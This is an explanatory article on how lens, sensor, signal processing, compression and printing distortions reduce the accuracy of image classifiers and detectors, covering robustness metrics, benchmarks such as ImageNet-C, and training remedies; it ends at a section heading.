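# How printing, digital processing and adversarial perturbation of images affect the accuracy of neural-network perception

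## Where distortions enter an image and how their effect is measured

In image recognition, a neural network automatically labels pictures or the objects within them. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running labelled pictures through the function and adjusting the numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. Car makers use these networks to find pedestrians and road signs, hospitals use them to read X-rays, and border agencies use them to compare a face with a passport photograph.

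Developers usually test neural networks on clean image files. In use, the networks receive images that have passed through a lens, a sensor, several layers of software and sometimes a printer, each of which changes the pixel values. Changes that nobody chose in order to fool the network, such as noise, blur or compression, are called corruptions, while changes computed to make it produce a wrong output are called adversarial perturbations.

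### From a road sign to a prediction

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trace the path of an image through the camera system of an autonomous vehicle. A stop sign, for example, reflects light onto the camera's sensor, which records a higher number wherever more light lands. Fog, rain, low sun and shadow alter that light before it reaches the camera.

The next distortions enter at the lens and during the exposure. Each point of the sign spreads into a small disc if the sign is out of focus (defocus blur), and into a streak if the car moves far enough during the exposure (motion blur). Lenses also pass less light towards the edges of the frame, which darkens them (vignetting). *An End-to-End Real-World Camera Imaging Pipeline* (2024) lists vignetting together with noise whose strength varies across the frame.

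The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements that measure brightness but not colour, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of colour filters. The most common is the Bayer pattern, with two green, one red and one blue element in every square of four. Shot noise enters at this stage because light arrives in discrete packets, and the number collected varies between exposures of the same sign. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, add Gaussian noise to images, a random error in every pixel that can appear in low light. Many sensors also read out line by line, so a sign that crosses the frame quickly appears slanted.

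The image signal processor (ISP) then turns the raw readings into a viewable picture. It uses neighbouring elements to estimate the two colours that each element did not measure (demosaicing), which can produce false colours along fine edges. It also reduces the number of brightness levels, corrects colour and tone, and smooths away noise along with some real texture. These stages are typical, but a modern ISP can have hundreds of proprietary ones, according to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017).

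Raw images are large, so the camera's image signal processor (ISP), or later a phone app or website, compresses them. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, discards fine detail block by block, and at strong settings it leaves visible squares and ripples around edges such as the letters on a sign. Transmission can lose or flip some of the data, causing stray coloured dots, missing bands or a frozen frame. A decoder turns the file back into pixels, and two decoders may produce slightly different pixel values from the same file because they round differently.

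Resizing is often the last step before the network, and it can be drastic. Many classifiers take an input of 224 by 224 pixels, while a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has about 239 times as many. Shrinking the whole photograph to that size reduces a sign 100 pixels wide to fewer than 6.

Some images are also printed and then photographed or scanned. Most printers have a few inks and imitate continuous tones with a pattern of dots (halftoning). They can reproduce only a certain range of colours, the gamut, and anything outside it shifts to a printable colour. Photographing the print adds new blur and noise to those already in the image. The paper may be tilted or glossy, and the printed dots can interfere with the sensor's grid to form moiré, a pattern of false stripes. A flatbed scanner avoids most of the tilt and uneven light.

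*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts distortions by where in this chain they arise: the environment, the sensor and optics, the ISP and compression, or data transfer. It does so because similar-looking damage can have different causes. Defocus, motion and heavy denoising all produce blur, but a network that handles one may still fail on another, because motion blur has a direction, defocus blur depends on distance, and denoising often smooths the whole frame evenly.

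The order of the steps matters too, and benchmarks often simplify it. For their test set ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich used software to add noise to finished photographs, after the camera's denoising and compression. Real sensor noise enters before those steps. The benchmark's pictures are also lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture in the "Gaussian noise" set has a little compression damage too.

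A person would still recognise the sign after nearly all of this, but a network may fail because its training tied it to particular pixel statistics. Networks learn to use any pixel patterns that correlate with the labels, which can include fine texture, edge sharpness and noise level as well as the object's shape. Training does not favour the features that people rely on. *ISP4ML* (2019) points out that standard labelled sets consist of colour images that a fixed ISP has already processed. Blur or grain that leaves the octagon and the word STOP legible can still push the pixel statistics outside the range of the training set, where training did not constrain the network's output.

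### Scores for classifiers and detectors

A classifier outputs one number for each label on a fixed list, which has 1,000 entries in the widely used ImageNet data set. The label with the highest number is its answer for the whole picture. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which this answer is right. A similar score for a vision-language model, which takes a picture and text and answers in text, is the share of questions it answers correctly.

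A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. Because a box can be roughly right, its fit is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5. The minimum IoU for a correct detection varies by benchmark. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 for PASCAL VOC, a general set of photographs, and 0.7 for KITTI, a driving set.

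Mean average precision (mAP) is calculated from these matches, and *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the steps. For one class, such as pedestrians, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the list. After each detection, it calculates precision, the share of detections so far that match a real object, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. It then plots precision against recall, fills in the dips in the curve, and takes the area under it as the average precision for that class. The mean over all classes is mAP.

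Many evaluations also average mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) writes as mAP@[.50:.05:.95]. These scores are not comparable with mAP at 0.5 alone. A distortion that shifts every predicted box slightly without hiding any object can lower the ten-threshold average while barely changing mAP at 0.5.

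The miss rate is the share of real objects that a detector fails to report, or 1 minus recall. Lowering the confidence required for a detection to count reduces misses but increases false alarms, so researchers on pedestrian detection often report a log-average miss rate. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that this is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

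### How far a picture has moved from the original

Other measures compare the distorted picture with the original and leave the network's answer out of it. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE): subtract one picture from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts this on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

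$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

A lower PSNR means more distortion. If every pixel value is off by 8, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 decibels. Doubling the error to 16 lowers the PSNR to about 24 decibels.

PSNR takes no account of what the errors look like. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, altered one photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210, or a PSNR of about 25 decibels. The five versions differ plainly in quality. They proposed instead a measure called structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two pictures in average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains after removing differences in brightness and contrast. Identical pictures score 1. On the boat, a uniform shift in brightness scored 0.99 and a contrast stretch 0.92, while scattered black and white pixels scored 0.77,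 blur 0.71 and JPEG compression 0.69.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced a measure called LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs two pictures through a trained neural network and computes the distance between the network's internal values, layer by layer. They fitted the measure's weights to human judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A score of zero means no difference, and higher scores mean larger differences. Such a measure is useful because blur, for example, greatly changes how a picture looks but raises the squared error only a little.

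Becker and colleagues use all three measures to describe how strong a distortion is, but they warn against using them to predict how a network will perform. For example, changing every pixel value by exactly 8 gives a PSNR of 30 decibels whether the direction of each change is random or chosen by an attacker. The classifier's answer can depend entirely on those directions.

### Average, fixed and worst-case change

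For noise, blur and weather, the usual interest is in the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Corruption robustness is how often a classifier *f* still outputs the right label *y* after a corruption *c* from a set *C* is applied to a test picture *x*, averaged over the corruptions. Ideally, each corruption would be weighted by how often it occurs in the world. In practice, ImageNet-C gives equal weight to 15 types of corruption at five severity levels each, and a given level is not equally strong across types.

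A fixed processing step, such as JPEG compression at a set quality or a particular resizing routine, involves no random draw because the system applies it to every picture. Developers can know the step in advance and train the network with it in place. To measure the step's effect, researchers compare the network's accuracy on the same pictures with and without it. The net change in accuracy can be misleading because opposite changes cancel out. If, in a hundred pictures, the step turns five right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point although nine answers have changed.

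Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a limit. With the common limit ε, which caps the change to any pixel value, it is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right for every permitted change δ:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \delta \text{ with } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\big)$$

Random testing is a poor way to measure worst-case accuracy. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 8, each can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so the number of possible pictures can have more than 185,000 digits. A network may be right on every randomly drawn version but wrong on one that an attacker computes from the network itself. Nobody can check all the versions, so published figures usually give accuracy under a particular attack, and a better attack may lower them.

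### Absolute and relative drops

If blurring images lowers one network's top-1 accuracy from 90% to 80% and a weaker network's from 40% to 30%, both have an absolute drop of 10 percentage points. The relative drop, which divides the loss by the starting accuracy, is 11% for the stronger network and 25% for the weaker. The stronger network looks worse affected when measured by the increase in errors, because its errors double from 10 to 20 per hundred images, while the weaker network's rise by only a sixth, from 60 to 70. Anyone choosing a camera system for bad conditions will care most about the remaining accuracy, which is 80% for the stronger network and 30% for the weaker.

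*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) reports both an absolute and a relative score for detectors. The absolute score, mean performance under corruption, is the detector's usual score averaged over 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. The relative score, relative performance under corruption, is that average divided by the detector's score on clean images. The paper ranks detectors by the absolute score. The relative score helps distinguish detectors that withstand corruption better from those that are better on all images.

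Hendrycks and Dietterich use a different measure for classifiers, the mean corruption error. Because some corruptions are harder than others, they divide a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and average the results. A value of 77 means that the network makes, on average, 77% as many errors as AlexNet, not that 77% of its answers are wrong. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on uncorrupted images to measure only the deterioration caused by corruption.

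### What an average over all objects can hide

mAP gives every class equal weight and does not account for an object's distance or speed. With ten classes, a 20-point fall in average precision for pedestrians lowers mAP by 2 points, and small gains on cars and lorries can offset that. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) points out that a car may not brake if its detector misses one pedestrian in its path, however many others it detects, and that mAP can still be high.

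The detector with the best mAP can still miss more objects than another detector. In *ROD-Dataset*, Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) tested six small detectors on obstacles that pedestrians meet in the street, and the one with the best mAP did not have the highest recall.

Distance makes the problem worse, because most pedestrians in a street scene are far away. In the validation images of CityPersons, a standard set of street scenes, Feifel and colleagues counted 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians in the background and 348 in the foreground. They set the boundary at about 22 metres, the distance a car at 30 kilometres per hour needs for an emergency stop. If a distortion made a detector miss 35 more foreground pedestrians, a tenth of that group, the miss rate over both groups would rise by only about 2 percentage points.

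The choice of metric can also change how detectors rank. Of the four detector designs compared, the one that ranked second on the usual log-average miss rate ranked last for near pedestrians when false alarms counted only if no pedestrian was close by. Seven of the 44 trained detectors missed one of the 348 near pedestrians in undistorted images, even at a confidence threshold of 0.01.

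## Noise and blur

The amount of shot noise in a photograph depends on how much light the sensor collects. If a sensor element collects N photons (packets of light) on average, its count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. That is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons but 10% at 100, which is why photographs taken in dim rooms look grainy. The electronics that turn the collected charge into a number add read noise, which is about the same size in every reading and so matters most in the darkest areas.

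Most experiments replace both with one simple model:

$$g = f + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here *f* is the clean picture, *g* is the noisy one, and *n* is an independent random error for each pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ = 0.08 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 20 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the mean squared error is σ² = 0.0064 and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/0.0064), or about 22 decibels. Real noise doesn't fit this model exactly, because shot noise varies with brightness and the camera's smoothing makes the errors of neighbouring pixels similar.

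Defocus blur arises when the lens brings the light from a point together in front of the sensor or behind it. Besides defocus and motion, Lébl, Šroubek and Flusser (2023), in *Impact of Image Blur on Classification and Augmentation of Deep Convolutional Networks*, list air turbulence and the finite size of the sensor elements as causes of blur. One formula covers all of these:

$$g = f * h + n$$

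The star stands for convolution. Each pixel of the blurred picture is a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights add up to 1 and form a small grid *h*, called the blur kernel. The kernel is a disc for defocus and a line for motion blur. Many experiments use a Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall off smoothly from the centre. Its σ is a width in pixels and is unrelated to the σ of noise.

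If camera movement shifts the image sideways by nine pixels during the exposure, a black vertical line one pixel wide on a white wall becomes a band nine pixels wide and a ninth as dark. A black post 30 pixels wide stays fully black in the middle, but its edges soften.

### Early tests on networks and people

Dodge and Karam (2016) ran the first large test of this kind in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each category, and made copies with noise, blur, lower contrast and two types of compression. Four classifiers of the time labelled the copies: VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and a version of AlexNet.

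Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most in all four networks. Even moderate blur lowered it considerably. At a noise level of 90 on the 0-to-255 scale, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still easily recognise the pictures. Lower contrast did much less damage, and compression mattered only at very low quality settings. The five distortions have no common unit of strength, so this ranking depends on the ranges that Dodge and Karam chose. VGG-16 was the most robust of the four networks.

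They also found that blurring one photograph of a cat hardly changed the output of VGG-16's first layer but greatly changed that of its last convolutional layer, so small early differences had grown through the network. Noise, however, triggered many of the first layer's filters.

A year later, Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested whether people also find such pictures hard. They recruited 15 people online, showed them 25 examples of each of ten dog breeds, then asked them to name the breed in noisy or blurred pictures. Each picture appeared first in its most distorted version and then in milder ones until the answer was right. They ran the same test on three networks.

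People and networks were about equally accurate on clean pictures, with people averaging 93%. On distorted pictures, people were much more accurate, even than networks given extra training on noise or blur, though that training used only 250 photographs. Blur reduced people's accuracy faster than noise did, while the reverse was true for the networks. Under strong distortion, the networks without extra training answered with the same one or two breeds for most pictures.

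Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran a larger laboratory comparison of people and three networks, with 12 kinds of image change, 16 everyday categories and 82,880 human answers. They showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks process each image in a single pass. People and the networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise and blur. Under strong noise, ResNet-152, one of the three networks, classified almost every image as a bottle.

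### ImageNet-C

These studies each used their own distortions and strengths, so nobody could compare their results directly. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a common test. Its 15 corruptions fall into four families. With $E_{s,c}$ as a network's error rate at severity level *s* of corruption *c*, the corruption error (CE) and the mean corruption error (mCE) are

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\text{CE}_c$$

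Published tables usually multiply both by 100. ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier that many studies use as a reference, has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise. AlexNet gets 88.6% of those pictures wrong, so ResNet-50 gets about 71% wrong, against 24% of clean pictures. The same calculation for all 15 corruptions gives these averages:

| Family | Corruptions | Wrong answers by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
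| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse (stray extreme pixels) | 74% |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 65% |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | 54% |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG | 54% |

ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet. It made fewer errors on corrupted pictures because it made fewer errors on all pictures. Its relative score, which counts only the deterioration from clean pictures, is 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Some larger designs improved on both measures, including ResNeXt-101, with an mCE of 62.2 and a relative score of 80.1.

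Denoising images before classifying them can increase errors. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard denoising program before ResNet-50, the mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. The program estimated the noise in each image and was supposed to leave clean images unchanged. They thought the error probably rose because the program also removed fine detail from images without noise, which hurt accuracy more than the denoising helped.

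### Reliance on texture

Losing fine detail may matter so much, even when an object's shape is still plain, because networks rely heavily on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested whether networks use shape at all, with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly go by the shape. A standard ResNet-50 classified the cat as "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

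The same network learned to rely on shape when trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that training on both ordinary and stylised pictures lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. This fits the texture explanation but does not prove it, because more varied training pictures may help for other reasons.

Camouflaged animals are a hard case because little besides edges and fine texture distinguishes a moth from the bark it sits on. In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) applied eight corruptions at five levels to 2,026 pictures of camouflaged objects. The networks mark the object's pixels instead of drawing a box around it. They are scored by Dice, which is twice the area shared by the marked and true regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. A perfect score is 1.

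SINet-v2 scored highest on clean pictures, at 0.734. Averaged over the five levels of each corruption, its score fell to 0.549 under motion blur, 0.566 under Gaussian noise and 0.580 under Gaussian blur, but stayed at 0.729 or higher under fog, darkening and lower contrast. The two other published networks, ZoomNet and PFNet, lost roughly 0.03 to 0.04 under those last three corruptions and far more under noise and blur. SINet-v2 did worst under motion blur, ZoomNet under Gaussian blur and PFNet under noise. The noise levels ran from 8 to 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, so the worked example of σ = 0.08 would fall between the second and third levels.

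### Frequency content

A more general account uses Fourier analysis, which treats a picture as a sum of regular wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up edges and texture. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured how corruptions affect each frequency. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it obscures the weaker high ones first. Blur removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

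In one experiment, researchers trained and tested classifiers on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy was above 30%. With only high frequencies left, the pictures were almost invisible to people, and accuracy was above 50%. Networks can therefore use patterns that people do not notice, and noise or blur can destroy those patterns while the picture still looks fine to people.

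Another experiment added a single wave of fixed strength to each picture and measured the error rate at each frequency. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made it much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest frequencies.

If this account is right, a network that ignores high frequencies should be more accurate on images with noise or blur and less accurate on images with fog. The top-1 accuracies of four versions of ResNet-50 are consistent with this prediction. One version filtered high frequencies out of its input, and another was trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image changes. Yin and colleagues did not apply the JPEG compression used in the published ImageNet-C files, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

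| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Trained with noise | High frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 54.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 56.6% |

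The filter also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by more than 5 points. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) describes this as a general drawback of making networks rely less on high frequencies.

Frequency alone does not determine whether training on noise helps a network handle another kind of corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but cannot ignore low ones because they carry most of the picture's content.

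### Small objects

Distortion can also leave detectors with too few pixels, especially for small objects. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) studied open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a text prompt names instead of a fixed list. It used three artificial distortions: pixelation, motion blur and turbulence (the wavering blur of hot air). Pixelation at level *s* shrinks the picture by a factor of 2ˢ in each direction and enlarges it again. At level 3, an object 32 pixels wide and high keeps only as much information as a 4-by-4 patch, while one ten times as wide and high keeps as much as a 40-by-40 patch.

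The table gives mAP, in percent, for five of the detectors on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. The three distortions are not matched in strength, so the detectors are easier to compare than the distortions.

| Detector | Clean | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Pro | 61.7 | 51.8 | 31.5 | 45.3 |
| GLIP-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-T | 50.4 | 29.2 | 18.9 | 32.7 |
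| YOLO-World-XL | 47.5 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 18.1 | 29.6 |

GLIP-T and YOLO-World-XL score almost the same on clean images and under motion blur, but GLIP-T scores twice as high as YOLO-World-XL on pixelated images, a difference that testing with motion blur alone would not have shown.

The distortions reduced accuracy much less for large objects than for those of 32 by 32 pixels or less. The loss was also small for pictures with a single object, and it grew once there were more than about three. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference. Crowded scenes tend to have smaller objects, so the effects of number and size are hard to separate.

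How much accuracy detectors lose to pixelation depends heavily on the test pictures. On ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller data sets, the detectors kept about 60% of their score on clean images under strong pixelation, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. About half of the pictures in ODinW-13 contain a single object, and only about 10% of its objects are small, against 42% in COCO.

Pathak and colleagues traced most of the differences between detectors to the backbone, the part of the network that first turns the picture into internal features. Detectors with similar backbones lost similar shares of their scores, even when the rest of the design differed. The size of the training set had only a weak to moderate link with robustness. In a related test, rewriting text prompts to mention low resolution made almost no difference, as would be expected if the features had already lost the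 detail.

### Training on distorted images

The main remedy is to add distorted pictures to the training set, which works well for the distortions included. After Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on pictures with uniform noise, in which every error within a range is equally likely, it classified such pictures more accurately than people did. But a network they trained on salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) did no better on uniform noise than guessing among the 16 categories, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

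Blur has the same problem. Lébl and colleagues trained a small network to recognise 38 faces under one type of blur and tested it on others. The kernels measured up to 125 by 125 pixels.

| Training blur | Tested on uniform blur | Tested on Gaussian blur | Tested on motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (equal weights in a square) | 99.6% | 46.6% | 38.6% |
| Gaussian | 24.8% | 99.9% | 55.7% |
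| Motion | 40.0% | 82.0% | 99.9% |

Training on motion blur helped with Gaussian blur far more than the reverse. The dataset had only one photograph of each person, so the task was artificial. With five kinds of animal, many photographs of each and much weaker blur, a mismatch between training and test blur reduced accuracy less. The network trained on uniform blur scored 72% on uniform blur and 58% on motion blur, and the one trained on Gaussian blur scored 70% on both.

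The strength of the training blur matters too. The face network handled blur sizes between those in its training set, even when the training sizes were 25 pixels apart. It handled larger blurs only up to about 10 pixels beyond the largest training size, so training gives little protection if a developer underestimates the worst blur in use.

Training on one distortion can reduce accuracy on another. The noise-trained ResNet-50 in the earlier table gained 25 points on Gaussian noise but lost 10 on fog. More varied changes to the training pictures help. AutoAugment improved accuracy on all six kinds of picture in that table, although its designers tuned it for clean pictures and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) goes further by adding wave patterns of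 many frequencies to the training pictures, which greatly reduced a network's sensitivity across the whole frequency range.

Training on related distortions also improves accuracy on a new one. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Yin and colleagues trained on every available corruption except one and tested on that one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 94% on Gaussian blur and from 54% to 90% on impulse noise, but only from 90% to 91% on fog. When Gaussian blur or impulse noise was left out, the training set still contained other kinds of blur and noise.

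Sayem built a small network, RobustCODLite, and trained it on all eight COD10K-C corruptions. It kept 92% of its clean-image score on corrupted images, compared with 88% for SINet-v2. Without corrupted images in training, its average score on corrupted images fell from 0.632 to 0.591, while its clean-image score barely changed. The test used the same eight corruption types as the training, so these results show how well such training works when the developer has correctly anticipated the distortions.

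A different approach varies picture quality during training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on pictures whose quality changed to mimic the development of human eyesight. These networks withstood noise, blur and weather effects better than the same networks trained in the ordinary way.

Extra training can also make a network worse at tasks it already does well. Pathak and colleagues retrained all of GLIP-T on street scenes in varied weather. Its score on foggy city streets rose from 21.4 to 26.9, but its mAP on COCO's everyday scenes fell from 46.6 to 3.0. When they froze the original network and trained only a small addition, the foggy-street score reached 28.2 and the COCO score fell less, to 33.4.

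### Large pretrained models

Many current networks were trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blur, noise and compression are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such networks on anything new. They evaluated 58 models, and average accuracy on ImageNet-C was close to 60% or higher. On a version with 16 broad categories, the scores levelled off, so the test hardly separated the better models. Choosing among 16 categories is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and those scores cannot be converted into an mCE.

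Researchers invented six image distortions that are not found on the web, including mosaics of other pictures, bent vertical lines and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Accuracy on these images was much lower and varied far more between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two large vision-language models from 2024, also found them difficult, as did people. The best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, whereas people had done better than networks in the results from 2017 and 2018.

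That reversal may not hold for every distortion. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared people and networks on pictures overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. At one of the stronger settings, even the best networks were wrong on about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews a test that compared 52 networks from 2021 or before with people on 17 sets of altered pictures, using more than 85,000 human answers. Networks trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to human robustness, and two surpassed it overall, but none came close to people on blurred pictures.

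CLIP is a widely used network that learns to match pictures with captions, and many vision-language models process pictures with a similar network. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) summarises two studies of CLIP. Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions and found that sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image network. Bao and colleagues found that as corruption grows, the internal features of different pictures move closer together, both within and between categories, which makes the categories harder to tell apart.

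Erol also blurred 100 pictures that two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M, had both handled correctly. The Gaussian kernel had a σ of 2 pixels, roughly severity level 2 in ImageNet-C. Each model then got three pictures wrong, too few errors to tell which is more robust to blur.

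## Lossy compression

People choose how strongly to compress an image, usually to fit a storage limit or a network connection, whereas noise and blur depend largely on light, focus and movement. An uncompressed colour image takes 24 bits per pixel, while a JPEG of good quality takes about 1 or 2. Much of that reduction comes from discarding information that no decoder can restore.

### How JPEG discards detail

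A JPEG encoder first converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. People see fine detail mainly in brightness, so many encoders then average the colour values over each square of four pixels. This halves the data, from 12 values per square to 6.

The encoder next divides the brightness and colour values into blocks of 8 by 8 and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block. The transform expresses the 64 values as a sum of 64 wave patterns and gives the strength, or coefficient, of each. Gandor and Nalepa (2022), in *First Gradually, Then Suddenly*, write it as

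$$F(u,v)=\tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here *f* is a value in the block, and *u* and *v* set how finely the pattern varies across and down. *C* is 1/√2 when its index is 0, and 1 otherwise. The coefficient for *u* = *v* = 0 gives the block's average, and those with higher indices give finer detail. This step is reversible.

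The main loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size *Q* from a table and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies it by *Q* again:

$$\hat F(u,v)=Q(u,v)\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

For example, a coefficient of 37 for a pattern with one full wave across the block and one down changes pixel values by up to about 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. With a quantization step of 16, the encoder rounds 37/16 = 2.3 to 2, and the decoder restores 2 × 16 = 32, which makes the pattern slightly weaker. With a step of 80, the encoder rounds 37/80 = 0.46 to 0, and the pattern disappears.

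The quality setting, from 1 to 100, scales the steps in the table. In the most common JPEG software, a step of 16 at quality 50 becomes 80 at quality 10. Every step reaches 255 at quality 1 and falls to 1 at quality 100, where rounding still causes a small loss. The encoder then compresses the whole numbers without further loss, and long runs of zeros take up very little space. The decoder reverses the process and rounds to whole pixel values.

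Strong quantisation leaves many blocks with little more than their average, so smooth areas such as sky break up into visible squares (blocking). Reproducing a sharp edge takes many fine patterns that cancel out on either side, so losing some of them leaves ripples beside the edge (ringing). Fine texture has small coefficients, which round to zero first, so grass or fabric turns smooth. Colour damage spreads further than brightness damage, because an 8-by-8 block of averaged colour covers 16 by 16 pixels.

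### Video and learned codecs

A codec is a method of encoding and decoding images or video. Video codecs such as H.264 and H.265 also divide the picture into blocks, transform them and quantise the coefficients. Before the transform, they predict each block from neighbouring parts of the same frame or from a similar block in another frame, shifted to allow for movement. The encoder stores only the shift and the remaining difference, which is small when little has changed. Errors can therefore carry over from one frame to the next until the encoder sends a complete new frame. Both codecs also smooth the borders between blocks, so at low bitrates the picture often looks smeared instead of blocky.

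H.265 needs roughly half the bitrate of H.264 for similar quality, according to *ViSTRA2* (2019). H.266 is the successor to H.265.

Learned codecs replace the fixed transform with one neural network that turns the picture into a compact set of numbers and another that rebuilds the picture from them. Developers train the two together to keep both files and errors small. *Recent Advances of End-to-End Video Coding Technologies for AVS Standard Development* (2026) reports that one such codec, iWaveV3, needs about 11% fewer bits than H.266 for still images of equal quality. Generative codecs also fill in plausible detail that the file does not contain, so the rebuilt picture can look sharp even where the detail is wrong.

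### Where accuracy starts to fall

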